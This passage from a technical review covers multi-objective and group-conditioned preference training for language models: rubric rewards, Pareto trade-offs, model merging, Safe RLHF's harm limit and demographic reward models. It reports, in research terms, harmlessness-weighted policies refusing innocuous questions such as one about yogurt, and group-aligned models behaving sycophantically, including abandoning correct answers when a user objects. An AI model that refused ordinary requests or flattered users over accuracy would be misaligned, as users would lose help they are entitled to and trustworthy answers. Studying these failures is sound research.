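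A verbosity score like the one in HelpSteer avoids this problem because it describes how long-winded an answer is without judging whether that is good or bad. The developer could give it a negative weight for the eighty and a positive one for the twenty. But somebody must have thought of verbosity in advance, and the developer must still find out which users prefer longer answers. Length is also unusually easy to add later, since a computer can count words. If people differed over an answer's tone, or over how readily it takes sides, the developer would probably need a new rubric and another round of ratings. A developer can detect that something is missing by checking held-out accuracy for each rater, but someone still has to work out what it is.

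### Whether named qualities make developers accountable

An advantage of naming qualities is that a developer can publish the list and outsiders can object to it. For example, *Safe RLHF* lists "Controversial Topics, Politics" as a harm category and describes it as discussions of divisive topics or political ideologies. Read literally, this could count an even-handed explanation of abortion law as a potential harm. Someone who thinks this is wrong can point to the category and ask the developer to change it, which they could not do with an unnamed pattern inferred from people's choices.

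A limit named in advance can also stay in place whatever users prefer. Anthropic's raters chose the more harmful reply in the harmlessness task because the instructions told them to. Their choices alone might have suggested that they consistently preferred harmful replies. The researchers could use the data to teach harmlessness because they knew what they had asked the raters. If some users really preferred harmful answers, a developer would have good reason not to let that preference shape the model's behaviour.

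The public cannot tell what a reward model has learned from the published name of a quality. Anthropic named harmlessness but left its meaning largely to the raters. When the team chose which raters to keep working with, about twenty people had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data. Researchers and raters later agreed on only about 63 per cent of a sample of comparisons. To understand what "harmless" means in such a model, an outsider would need the instructions, some information about the raters and the reward model's error rate. Even in *Safe RLHF*, which published 14 categories of harm, the cost model misclassified about one answer in seven as harmful or harmless.

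Chen and colleagues object that people's preferences are more complex than any set of axes a designer specifies. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) offers only limited evidence against this, because its guidelines told raters to focus on substance. The study used a language model to classify the reasons raters gave for their choices, looking for 24 factors beyond the five attributes. Factors closely related to the five appeared in 90.1 per cent of the reasons, while matters of style appeared in 5.9 per cent and the tendency to echo the user's views in 1.4 per cent. The paper attributes the low figures to the guidelines, and cites earlier work in which style and agreement with the user substantially influenced people's judgements. Other people may care about more than these raters wrote under this rubric.

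The objection applies within a single named quality too. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 clauses where the relevance model contradicted the human label, and in every case the disagreement was about whether background information counted as relevant. The sample is small, and these were the model's errors, not disputes between raters. Still, people who like short answers could easily mark background as irrelevant where people who like detail would keep it. A single reward for relevance would then hide their disagreement, just as a single reward for everything would. Adding more qualities would not solve this, because training one reward per quality assumes that everyone means the same thing by each quality.

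The objection is weaker against limits on harm. A list of prohibited harms doesn't have to describe what people like, so it can work even if their tastes vary in ways that nobody has named. But it has to cover the harms that matter. Under the *Safe RLHF* rules, an answer counts as safe if its only danger falls outside the 14 categories.

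## Training a model on several rewards at once

When a model is trained on a separate reward for each quality, the rewards often disagree, so training needs a rule for trading one quality against another. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) scored pairs of answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and the two reward models ranked the answers in the same order only about 26 per cent of the time. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning worked on rules for these trade-offs long before language models existed.

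### Trade-offs and the Pareto front

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each answer a vector of rewards $(r_1, \dots, r_K)$, one for each objective. A policy's score on an objective is the average reward of its answers. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. Any policy that scores higher than one of these on some objective must score lower on at least one other.

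A policy that scores 7 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness dominates one that scores 6 and 5. It does not dominate one that scores 5 and 8, and choosing between those two requires a judgement about how much each quality matters. Most methods express that judgement as a set of weights $w_k$, which are never negative and add up to one. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

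Turning several rewards into one number is called scalarization, and this weighted sum is its most common form. Without the KL penalty, and with every weight above zero, the policy with the highest weighted sum always lies on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. If a weight is zero, training may miss improvements on that objective that were possible without lowering any other reward.

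### What a weighted sum can reach

Suppose a developer is choosing among three policies. Policy A scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, A's weighted score is $10w$, B's is $10(1-w)$ and C's is 4. At least one of A and B always scores 5 or more, so no weighting selects C, even though C has the highest minimum score.

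The developer has a fourth option, which is to keep both A and B and toss a coin for each prompt. The average scores are then (5, 5), which dominates C. C is therefore no longer on the Pareto front, and rejecting it was correct. With equal weights, the coin toss has the same weighted score as A and B, 5, so linear weighting does not rule it out. Once randomization is allowed, then, the example does not support the claim in *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) that linear weighting rules out policies that favour a particular objective, such as the worst-served one.

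However many policies there are, every point on the Pareto front maximises some weighted sum of the rewards if a developer can mix the policies freely. Lee and colleagues caution that free mixing is an idealisation, since a single neural network may be unable to reproduce the mixture. A developer can avoid this problem by storing several models and drawing one at random.

Xiong and Singh's own algorithm returns such a mixture. The developer first defines a target region of acceptable scores. Each round trains a policy on a weighted sum of the rewards, averages its scores with those of earlier rounds, and sets the next weights to match the direction of the shortest path from that average to the target. If the target is at least 5 on both objectives and the first round produces A, the average is (10, 0). The shortest path to the target increases only harmlessness, so the second round puts all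 the weight on harmlessness and produces B. The average of A and B, both found by linear weighting, is (5, 5), which meets the target.

So the claim is too strong, but it points to a practical difficulty. Suppose the reference model gives the answers of A, B and C equally often, and $\beta = 0.05$. With equal weights, the best policy is almost exactly the coin toss. If the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the best policy gives A's answer 98 per cent of the time. A developer who tries a few evenly spaced weights could easily see only the extremes.

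Balanced averages may also be the wrong goal. Half dangerous answers and half refusals could average (5, 5) without a single answer that is both fairly helpful and fairly safe. A developer who wants every answer to be balanced can combine each answer's rewards with a formula that Xiong and Singh take from social choice theory:

$$r(x,y) = \Big(\sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x,y)^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1.$$

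With equal weights and $p = 1/2$, an answer scoring (10, 0) gets 2.5 and one scoring (4, 4) gets 4. C now wins, so linear weighting does rule out the best policy for this goal. But the algorithm applies the formula to a policy's average scores, which gives the coin toss 5 and C 4.

### Training again for each weighting

The most direct procedure is to choose a weighting, run reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards, and repeat for every other weighting a user might want. Lee and colleagues did this for helpfulness and harmlessness at eleven weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the runs took 101.94 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) in total, or about nine per run. The same spacing would require 66 runs for three qualities and 1,001 for five.

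An early way to reduce the cost of each run was multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. It adapts DPO to several rewards. The difficulty is that the comparisons cover only one quality, say helpfulness, while the policy should serve a weighted sum. MODPO therefore uses a reward model for the other quality, harmlessness, and subtracts its contribution:

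$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,\Delta - w_s\,\big[r_s(x,y_1)-r_s(x,y_2)\big]}{w_h}\right).$$

Here $w_h$ and $w_s$ are the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, $r_s$ is the harmlessness reward, and $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$. For the best policy, $\beta\Delta$ equals the difference between the two answers' weighted sums of rewards. Subtracting the weighted difference in harmlessness and dividing by $w_h$ gives the difference in helpfulness, which can be inferred from the raters' choices.

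For example, suppose 80 per cent of raters find $y_1$ more helpful than $y_2$, which implies a helpfulness gap of 1.39 points, but $y_1$ scores two points lower for harmlessness. With equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula fits the raters' choices when $\Delta$ is about $-3.1$. Training on those choices therefore cuts the odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ to about a twentieth of what they were. Most raters chose $y_1$, but its advantage in helpfulness is smaller than its disadvantage in harmlessness.

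Zhou and colleagues needed 4.0 GPU hours to train one model with MODPO on a safety task, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. For long answers to factual questions, MODPO took 9.4 GPU hours and reinforcement learning took 34.0. In a test with simulated feedback on safety, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good overall, with somewhat better helpfulness and slightly worse harmlessness. Automatic evaluators rather than people judged the results. MODPO still requires a separate run and stored model for each weighting, which later work has tried to avoid.

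### Setting a limit on harm

A developer can set a limit on harm and make the model as helpful as possible within it, instead of choosing a weight for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues did this in Safe RLHF, using the cost model described earlier, whose zero point separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, write the aim as maximising the helpfulness reward, minus the KL penalty, while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero.

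Safe RLHF pursues this aim with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable price on harm written $\lambda$. If $J_r$ is the policy's average helpfulness reward and $J_c$ its average cost, the procedure solves (leaving out the KL penalty)

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\, J_c(\pi).$$

The developer sets a limit on harm, and training adjusts a multiplier, $\lambda$, to meet it. Training alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ held fixed and updating $\lambda$, which rises if the average harm score is above zero and falls if it is below. At each step the policy learns from a weighted sum, and $\lambda = 3$ is equivalent to weights of 25 per cent on helpfulness and 75 per cent on avoiding harm.

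A single multiplier can only control the average, so many very safe answers may offset a few dangerous ones. Training also doesn't reward further safety once the model is within the limit. That may explain a result from Li and colleagues, who ran Safe RLHF on Mistral-7B as a comparison for their own method. The helpfulness score rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but the share of harmless answers hardly changed, going from 69.2 to 68.4 per cent. The starting model's average harmlessness score was already positive. If zero marks the limit on that scale, as it does in the cost model, the model met the limit before Safe RLHF, even though almost a third of its answers were harmful.

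### Merging separately trained models

Rewarded Soups (2023) needs only one training run per quality. All runs start from the same model and use one reward each. To serve a weighting, the developer averages the resulting models parameter by parameter,

$$\theta(w) = \sum_{k} w_k\, \theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters of the model trained on quality $k$. *Personalized Soups* (2023) also merges separately trained models in this way. In the 80/20 case, a developer could train one model to be brief and another to be detailed, then blend them differently for each user without further training.

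Nothing guarantees that the blend is the best policy for its weights. An exact formula does exist, but it averages the logarithms of the models' probabilities instead of their parameters:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}.$$

The formula holds because each $\pi_k$ is the reference model multiplied by $e^{r_k/\beta}$, so multiplying the powers adds up the weighted rewards. Multi-objective decoding (2024) applies this formula approximately, one token at a time, but it has to run every model at each step. Averaging parameters would give the same result if the scores a network computes for possible next tokens were a linear function of its parameters. That may be nearly true for small changes to a model, but the approximation becomes less reliable as the models' parameters grow more different.

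In the practical version of their algorithm, Xiong and Singh used multi-objective decoding and adjusted the weights over seven rounds. They measured how far the policy's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness fell short of a target region. When both objectives had equal importance, their method's distance was 0.015, compared with 0.103 for multi-objective decoding alone and 0.078 for Rewarded Soups. For harmlessness and humour, the adjusted weights were sometimes no better than multi-objective decoding alone. Every policy in this version comes from a linear weighting, so the gains show that searching for weights helps but are not evidence that the method reaches policies that weighted sums cannot.

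*Bone Soups* (2025) improved on Rewarded Soups by training each model on an uneven mixture of rewards, such as 70 and 30 per cent, and correcting for the imbalance when merging the models. Lee and colleagues confirmed the improvement but found that the trade-offs between rewards collapsed at some mixtures, including the 60/40 split recommended in the original paper.

### One model that takes the weights as input

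A developer can also train a single model to follow reward weights given in its prompt. During training, the procedure draws a different set of weights for each prompt, adds them to the text and uses them to score the answer. After training, a user can change the trade-off between rewards by changing the weights in the prompt.

In April 2026, He, Yang and colleagues published a method of this kind, Multi-Objective Control, in *One Model for All*. It maximises the weighted sum and penalises the model if its average rewards are too far from the weights, so a user who asks for weights of 0.8 and 0.2 should get rewards close to 0.8 and 0.2. The method recalculates at every step how much the weighted sum and the penalty each count. He, Yang and colleagues report that it can train a seven-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor.

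In a toy task, a simulated fisherman could catch fish or gather wood. Nine agents trained on different weighted sums each did mostly one or the other, much like policies A and B above. One model trained with Multi-Objective Control followed the requested balance closely. But with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, rewards of 0.9 on both objectives are better than rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, yet the penalty counts the high second reward as an error, and only the weighted sum favors the better result.

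Lee and colleagues published a second method, MAESTRO, in October 2026. Its prompts begin with an instruction stating a weighting, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Its main innovation is how it chooses which weightings to train on. Earlier methods drew them from a fixed distribution, which can neglect the difficult ones. For example, if 10 per cent of weightings are difficult, losing one point on those and gaining one on the rest raises a policy's average score by 0.8 points but lowers its worst score. The best fixed distribution also varied with the pair of rewards. Of three tested, the one concentrated on even weightings did best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness.

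MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution of weightings during training. In each round, it draws eight weightings, has the model answer a prompt under each and scores the answers. It then shifts the distribution towards weightings with low weighted scores and trains the model on 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution.

The table shows results for helpfulness and harmlessness on one dataset. Hypervolume is the area of score combinations that at least one policy matches or beats on both scores, measured from a fixed low point. From (0, 0), for example, a policy at (4, 4) covers an area of 16 and one at (5, 5) covers 25. The table includes two older single-model methods from 2024: Rewards-in-Context, which trains a model to imitate answers with stated scores, and Panacea, which builds the reward weights into the network's layers.

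| Method | Training runs or models | GPU hours | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for each weighting | 11 | 101.94 | not reported |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 18.53 | 8.79 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 | 9.48 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.12 | 6.60 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 | 7.72 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 | 10.59 |

MAESTRO takes about as much compute as a single run of the retraining approach. When each method was scored at the reward weighting where it did worst, MAESTRO got 0.76 and Bone Soups came second with 0.41. MAESTRO also kept its lead when reward models not used in training scored the answers, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. On summaries, where brevity and faithfulness conflict less, MAESTRO's hypervolume was nearly the same as Bone Soups'. All of these scores come from reward models, and the language model dates from 2023, so the ranking may not hold for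 people's judgements or for current systems.

MAESTRO moves towards weights where the model's weighted score is low, rather than those where the score is furthest below the best achievable. With policies A and B from the earlier example, the best possible weighted score is 10 at either extreme but only 5 at equal weights. The procedure would therefore move towards equal weights even if the model were already doing as well as possible there.

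More generally, a higher weight magnifies a reward model's mistakes. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Anthropic's data, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer innocuous questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while the one held back for testing gave them low scores. Every method in the comparison had this problem.

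### Rewards on different scales

If two reward models have equal weights, multiplying every score from one of them by ten has the same effect as changing the weights to 91 and 9 per cent. This can change which policy has the highest weighted sum.

Equal weights on Bradley-Terry rewards do not give two qualities equal importance, because each reward's scale depends on how consistently raters choose. If 95 per cent of raters find one answer more helpful and 60 per cent find the other more harmless, the answers differ by 2.94 points on helpfulness but only 0.41 on harmlessness. Harmlessness would then need about 88 per cent of the weight for the more harmless answer to score higher overall. Yet the raters may have been less consistent about harmlessness because it was harder to judge, not because it mattered less.

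One remedy is to rescale each reward to run from 0 to 1, but this requires knowing its highest and lowest values. When choosing weightings, MAESTRO avoids this requirement by comparing each reward with the others in the same batch. The policy still learns from the raw weighted sum, however, so what "80% harmless" means still depends on the reward models' scales.

Rankings from non-linear formulas, unlike those from weighted sums, also depend on where each score's zero is set, which comparison data don't determine. With $p = 1/2$ and equal weights, (4, 4) scores 4 and (10, 0) scores 2.5. If the developer adds ten points to every score, the pairs become (14, 14) and (20, 10), and the second now scores higher, at about 14.6 to 14. Xiong and Singh set the zero point by assuming that a known baseline policy has a given average score on each objective. Safety labels like those in Safe RLHF can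 also set it.

### Conflicting gradients

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. Each reward has a gradient, which points in the direction that raises that reward fastest. The longer the gradient, the more a small step in that direction raises the reward. If two gradients point in partly opposite directions, a step along their sum can raise one reward while lowering the other.

Li and colleagues' method, gradient-adaptive policy optimization (GAPO), builds on an older technique called multiple-gradient descent, which finds the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the objectives' gradients. A small enough step along this vector improves every objective, unless its length is zero, in which case no small step can. But the result depends heavily on the shortest gradient, which may belong to an objective with little left to gain. Before computing the vector, GAPO therefore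 divides each gradient by its length or, in a second version, by the square of its length.

An example with two parameters shows the difference. Suppose the first objective has gradient (10, 0) and the second has gradient (−1, 1). The table gives the initial rate at which each objective changes along three directions.

| Direction of the step | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gradients | +90 | −8 |
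| Multiple-gradient descent | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| GAPO, dividing by length | +1.46 | +0.21 |

Training on the sum of the rewards sacrifices the second objective. Multiple-gradient descent improves both objectives at the same rate. GAPO also improves both but favours the first, where a small change has more effect.

On Mistral-7B, training for helpfulness alone reduced the share of harmless answers to 38.9 per cent. Training for harmlessness alone raised it to 99.5 per cent but lowered the helpfulness score from 2.33 to −7.21. GAPO scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, with 83.8 per cent of answers harmless. Multiple-gradient descent, an older method, scored 7.34 and 5.94. Because GAPO scored higher on both, a different balance between the objectives cannot explain the gap, and multiple-gradient descent must have stopped short of the Pareto front.

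To save memory, Li and colleagues calculate the gradients only for the network's last layer, so the guarantee of improving every objective does not strictly cover the whole model. The guarantee is also lost in the version that lets users set weights, because that version adds up the rescaled gradients in the requested proportions. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the example above, the second objective would get worse. No method of this kind can remove a real trade-off, because no change can improve every objective at once on the Pareto front.

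### Weights that users cannot state

All these methods require somebody to supply the weights or the limit. Few users could say whether they want harmlessness weighted at 70 or 80 per cent, and even a considered answer would mean little unless they knew how the rewards were scaled.

A user could instead compare how several policies behave and choose the one that suits them best, without anyone having to state how to weight the rewards. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (July 2026) take this approach in *LEMUR*, a method for simulated robots. It learns a separate reward from the comparisons of each "teacher", then trains a set of policies that each use different weights for the teachers. For a language model, choosing a policy could mean reading sample answers from several of them.

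LEMUR only partly solves the problem. It never infers the weights between teachers from feedback. Its main version also requires each teacher's weights over the underlying objectives, such as speed and energy use, to generate its questions. Teachers must judge which of two behaviours is better under a particular weighting close to their own, which a person might find as hard as stating the weights. Adikari and colleagues report that a simpler version, without weightings in the questions, still learns useful compromises.

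Xiong and Singh propose estimating the weights from the reasons people give. Raters say which quality differs most between two answers and which answer is better on it. Xiong and Singh assume that the probability of naming quality $k$ is proportional to $e^{w_k|\Delta r_k|}$, where $\Delta r_k$ is the gap between the answers on that quality. If helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5, and the gaps are two points for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, a rater would name helpfulness 62 per cent of the time. If raters name it more often than that, its estimated weight goes up. The developer still has to list the qualities, but nobody has to set the weights by hand.

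Sometimes a person cannot choose between two answers because each is better in a different way. Developers usually discard such cases, but Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that these cases contain information about where objectives conflict. Their model lets a rater prefer either option, call the two equally good or call them incomparable, and infers several rewards from these labels. An "incomparable" label becomes more likely as the gap between the options on one objective diverges from the gap on another. With suitable settings, the model gives about an 88 per cent chance that a rater prefers an option scoring three points higher on both of two objectives. If the option instead scores three points higher on the first and three lower on the second, the chance of an "incomparable" label is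 about 95 per cent.

The approach is so far theoretical. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they require can have a convex training loss. Without this bowl shape, which has a single lowest level, fitting may settle on a solution that is not the best one. They also assume that the developer knows how many objectives there are. The developer cannot tell from the labels which inferred reward stands for which objective, because swapping two rewards does not change any predicted probability.

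## Training rewards for groups named in advance

A developer can group the people who judge an answer instead of splitting the answer into qualities. Raters still say which answer they prefer overall, but each comparison carries a label such as the rater's country, sex, online community or professional role. This is also a top-down approach, because the developer chooses the labels in advance.

### Separate rewards or a shared one

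The simplest procedure is to sort the comparisons by group and fit a Bradley-Terry reward to each set. A developer can also fit one reward model to all the comparisons and give it the group $g$ as an extra input:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, g) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,g) - r(x,y_2,g)\big).$$

If each group has its own reward model, that model has to learn everything from the group's own data, even what all groups agree on, such as that an answer should address the question. A shared model can learn what the groups agree on from everyone's data, and needs a group's own data only to learn how that group differs. But a small group has little influence on the shared model's training, so its reward may end up close to everyone else's.

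Either procedure would recover both tastes if the eighty raters who like short answers lived in one country and the twenty who like detail lived in another, but group labels such as country rarely match tastes that closely.

### Predicting a group's views from a few answers

In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) designed a shared model for groups with little data. They used opinion surveys instead of comparisons between AI answers. One source was OpinionQA, which links multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to American respondents' answers and demographic details. They measured a group's preference for an option as the share of its members who chose it.

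A language model first turns each question, together with one of its options, into a list of numbers $e_i$. A separate network then receives $m$ of these lists with the group's shares $s_i$ and has to predict the shares for the rest. Training repeats this with randomly chosen groups and different values of $m$, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\Big[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(s_i \mid e_i,\,(e_1,s_1),\dots,(e_m,s_m)\big)\Big].$$

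Because the network has learned to infer a group's views from examples, it can predict a new group's views from some of that group's answers, without further training.

Zhao, Dang and Grover tested this on 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries, always on groups left out of training. With 15 or 20 examples from a new group, their method predicted the real shares more accurately than any other method they tried. Its matching score was 7.1 per cent higher than the next-best method's for the American groups and 8.4 per cent higher for the countries. The next-best method, which fine-tuned a whole language model to learn from examples, also took about 4.7 times as long to train.

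Fitting a separate reward model to each group did worse than fine-tuning the language model on that group's answers. Zhao, Dang and Grover suspect that the reward models overfit, matching their few examples so closely that they predicted new cases badly. Putting a group's answers into an ordinary language model's prompt did even worse, leaving the model further from the group's views than it was with no examples.

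The network could replace a reward model in training, but these experiments show only that it predicts survey answers. A group's opinion on gun laws also differs from its opinion of an assistant's answer about them, because someone may hold a firm view and still want to hear both sides.

### Communities and roles

*ComPO* (2024) takes its groups from Reddit's discussion communities. It presents a dataset of community preferences in five domains and a form of preference training in which the model receives the community along with the prompt, so that the policy becomes $\pi(y \mid x, g)$ in the notation used here. Both human and language-model judges preferred the model's answers to those of the baselines. In examples where the human judges were unanimous, its tone suited the community, while the baseline answers were generic. *ComPO* leaves open how much data a community needs and what to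 do for a community with none.

A community label has an advantage over a demographic one because people choose their communities and can belong to several. The same person may want blunt criticism in one forum and encouragement in another, and a model that conditions on the forum can provide both without assuming anything about the person's age or sex. Similarly, Wu and Bodhwani point out that a role may reflect the responsibilities of a situation instead of a stable personal preference, so a developer should not treat "nurse" as another demographic category.

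### How many people each group needs

Labels quickly divide a sample into very small cells. Suppose a developer recruits 1,500 people and divides them by five regions, two sexes, three age bands and two levels of education. That makes 60 cells, with an average of 25 people in each. If half the people in a cell prefer the short answer, the standard error of the measured share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25}} = 0.10,$$

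or 10 percentage points. A 95 per cent margin of error is therefore about 20 points either way. If the true share were 50 per cent in every cell, the developer could still expect two or three of the 60 to show a share below 30 or above 70 per cent, and might take them for groups with distinctive tastes.

Collecting more comparisons from the same people has limited benefit. If each person always chooses the same way, a hundred judgements from each of 25 people give no more information about their group than one judgement from each. Reducing the standard error to three points in every cell would take nearly 17,000 people, and more in practice because some combinations of labels are rare.

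The developer could define groups by one label at a time, which keeps the groups large. But then a young woman with a degree belongs to several groups whose rewards may conflict, and somebody must decide which reward to use.

Another remedy is partial pooling, which Wu and Bodhwani recommend for sparse groups if the developer states the assumptions. It moves each cell's estimate towards the overall average, especially when the cell is small. Suppose the true shares in the 60 cells have a standard deviation of five points and the sampling error is ten points. The best weight on the cell's own data is then $5^2/(5^2+10^2)$, or 20 per cent. If the overall share is 50 per cent and a cell of 25 people shows 70 per cent, the pooled estimate is 54 per cent.

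This protects the developer from inventing differences, but a small group that really is unusual gets an estimate close to the majority's.

### Differences between groups and within them

Even a perfectly measured difference between groups may be little help in predicting what an individual prefers. Suppose half of the 100 raters are under 40, and 15 of the 20 who like detail are in that half. Then most raters in both groups prefer short answers, 70 per cent of the younger ones and 90 per cent of the older ones.

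A reward model that uses age predicts "short" for both groups, even though a 20-point gap would look important in a survey report, because most people in each group prefer short answers. It is right about 80 of the 100 people, the same number as a reward model without age. The total variance in preferences is 0.16, of which only 0.01 lies between the age groups and 0.15 lies within them. Age would help a developer reproduce each group's shares, but not give each person the right answer.

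How much groups differ also depends on which label defines them. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built training data from OpinionQA and kept only the questions on which groups had different most common answers. Of 1,065 training questions, 939 remained for Democrats and Republicans, but only 450 for men and women. These counts overstate the divide between people. If 51 per cent of men and 49 per cent of women choose the first of two options, their most common answers differ even though the two groups answered almost identically.

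Few experiments directly measure how well group labels predict what individuals choose. Zhao, Dang and Grover took 100 respondents from each of 15 surveys and predicted 18 of each person's answers from 12 others. On all 15 topics, their method beat the alternatives, which included describing the person's demographic attributes (such as income, religion and age) to a language model. However, their method used a network trained for the task, while the language model had no such training, which may explain part of the advantage.

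Wu and Bodhwani's survey concludes that labels are most defensible for defining and auditing a population, because people within a group can differ substantially and a label does not explain why a particular person holds a belief. The survey still lists as a priority a comparison of labels with people's own judgements, using the same questions and similar training budgets. Until someone does this, it is plausible that labels predict individuals poorly, but there is no reliable general figure for how poorly.

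### Estimating opinion with and without demographic groups

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tested whether labels help to predict a whole country's opinions. Their method trains no reward and works entirely through prompts. For a given question and country, a language model picks the relevant attributes. It always includes age and gender, and can add education, religion and ethnicity. The procedure forms every combination of these attributes, and the model removes implausible ones. The model then describes a typical member of each remaining group and writes one to three perspectives that such a person might hold. A language model predicts the distribution of answers from each perspective, and the procedure averages the predictions within each group and then across groups.

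The test covered 28,763 question-country pairs, with an average of 32 groups and 88 perspectives per pair. The table shows the distance between predicted and real answer shares, where zero is a perfect match. All groups count equally.

| Language model | Full method | Without demographic groups | One perspective per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.287 | 0.302 | 0.306 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.267 | 0.311 | 0.340 |
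| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.268 | 0.306 | 0.385 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.276 | 0.315 | 0.396 |

Removing the groups made the predictions worse for all four models, so the labels carried useful information. Keeping the groups but giving each only one perspective made the predictions even worse. A developer who names groups and treats each as having one view may do worse than one who generates varied views without labels.

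The pattern was less regular on a subset of questions about health and the environment. Mistral-7B did best there with one perspective per group (0.275, against 0.328 for the full method), and removing the groups also improved its results slightly.

A language model wrote all the perspectives, so the experiment shows which structure improves a model's guesses about the public, not how real people vary. However, Wu, Chen and colleagues also checked smaller groups against individual respondents' survey answers, and found that using several perspectives reduced the error for those groups by 29.9 per cent. The small-cell problem affects those reference figures too, because splitting a national survey of 1,500 people into 32 equal groups leaves about 47 people in each, with a standard error of about seven percentage points. The plausibility filter also risks removing real minorities whose combination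 of attributes the model rates as unlikely.

### Side effects of aligning a model to a group

Training a model to express a group's views may also change how it behaves on unrelated questions. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues looked for changes in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. They aligned four language models to each of 13 groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They used three methods (a description in the prompt, imitation of chosen replies, and DPO), which gave them 156 versions to test.

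OpinionQA contains no conversations, so the team had a language model rewrite each survey question as a user's message and write replies arguing for each option. The "chosen" reply argued for the group's most common answer, and the "rejected" reply argued for a different one. The team discarded neutral replies. This method assumes that people want an assistant to take their group's side, and respondents who would have preferred a balanced reply had no way to say so.

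With DPO, every group's model chose that group's most common answer more often on new questions, but the gains were unequal. The table gives averages over the four language models.

| Group | Before training | After DPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |

Both groups in each pair had the same number of training examples on the same questions, but their results still differed. The differences by education and income were too small to separate from chance. Describing the group in the prompt had little effect on how well the models matched its answers.

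To measure sycophancy, the team used factual questions and Reddit posts in which the community had judged the author to be in the wrong. Neither stated a group, although human annotators could sometimes infer the author's gender or marital status from the posts. The measures of sycophancy moved in opposite directions, so averaging them would hide much of the change from training. Models aligned to Democrats affirmed authors more warmly than those aligned to Republicans, scoring 2.93 against 2.66 on a five-point scale. But when the user challenged a correct answer by writing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the Democratic models switched to a wrong answer on 10 per cent of questions, compared with 13 per cent for the Republican models.

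The sycophancy scores may partly reflect moral views the models learned in training, as Zhao, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. In one post, a father had refused to let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. A Democrat-aligned model called him a concerned parent but questioned his decision, while the Republican-aligned version told him he was not in the wrong. The most similar training question asked about the emphasis placed on encouraging girls, and Democrats and Republicans had answered it differently. The first reply was warmer and the second agreed more with his decision, so a single sycophancy score cannot rank them.

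The team trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the results. It also did not train models on randomly formed groups of respondents, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the demographic division and how much from training on any set of one-sided opinions.

### Whether groups can check how a model represents them

The best argument for named groups is that other people can check the results. Suppose one group chooses option A 80 per cent of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20 per cent of the time. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall share of 50 per cent right. Wu and Bodhwani use an example of this kind to show that only separate results for each group reveal the error. Separate results also revealed the unequal gains of men and women. Outsiders can object, as they can with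 a published list of qualities, and members of a named group can also ask to be consulted. Wu, Chen and colleagues say that their generated estimates should not replace surveys or consultation with affected communities.

This answers the worry that nobody could hold the developer to account, but it doesn't settle who speaks for the group. The models in the sycophancy study learned only each group's most common answer, even where a large minority had chosen another. The researchers also counted independents with the party they leaned towards, dropped those who leaned towards neither, and put divorced, separated and widowed people into one group.

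An audit can also lead a developer to the wrong remedy. With the 100 raters above, an audit by age would show that a model giving only short answers satisfies 90 per cent of older people and 70 per cent of younger ones. If the developer then gave all younger users detailed answers, the change would please 15 of them and disappoint 35, and the five older people who want detail would still not get it.

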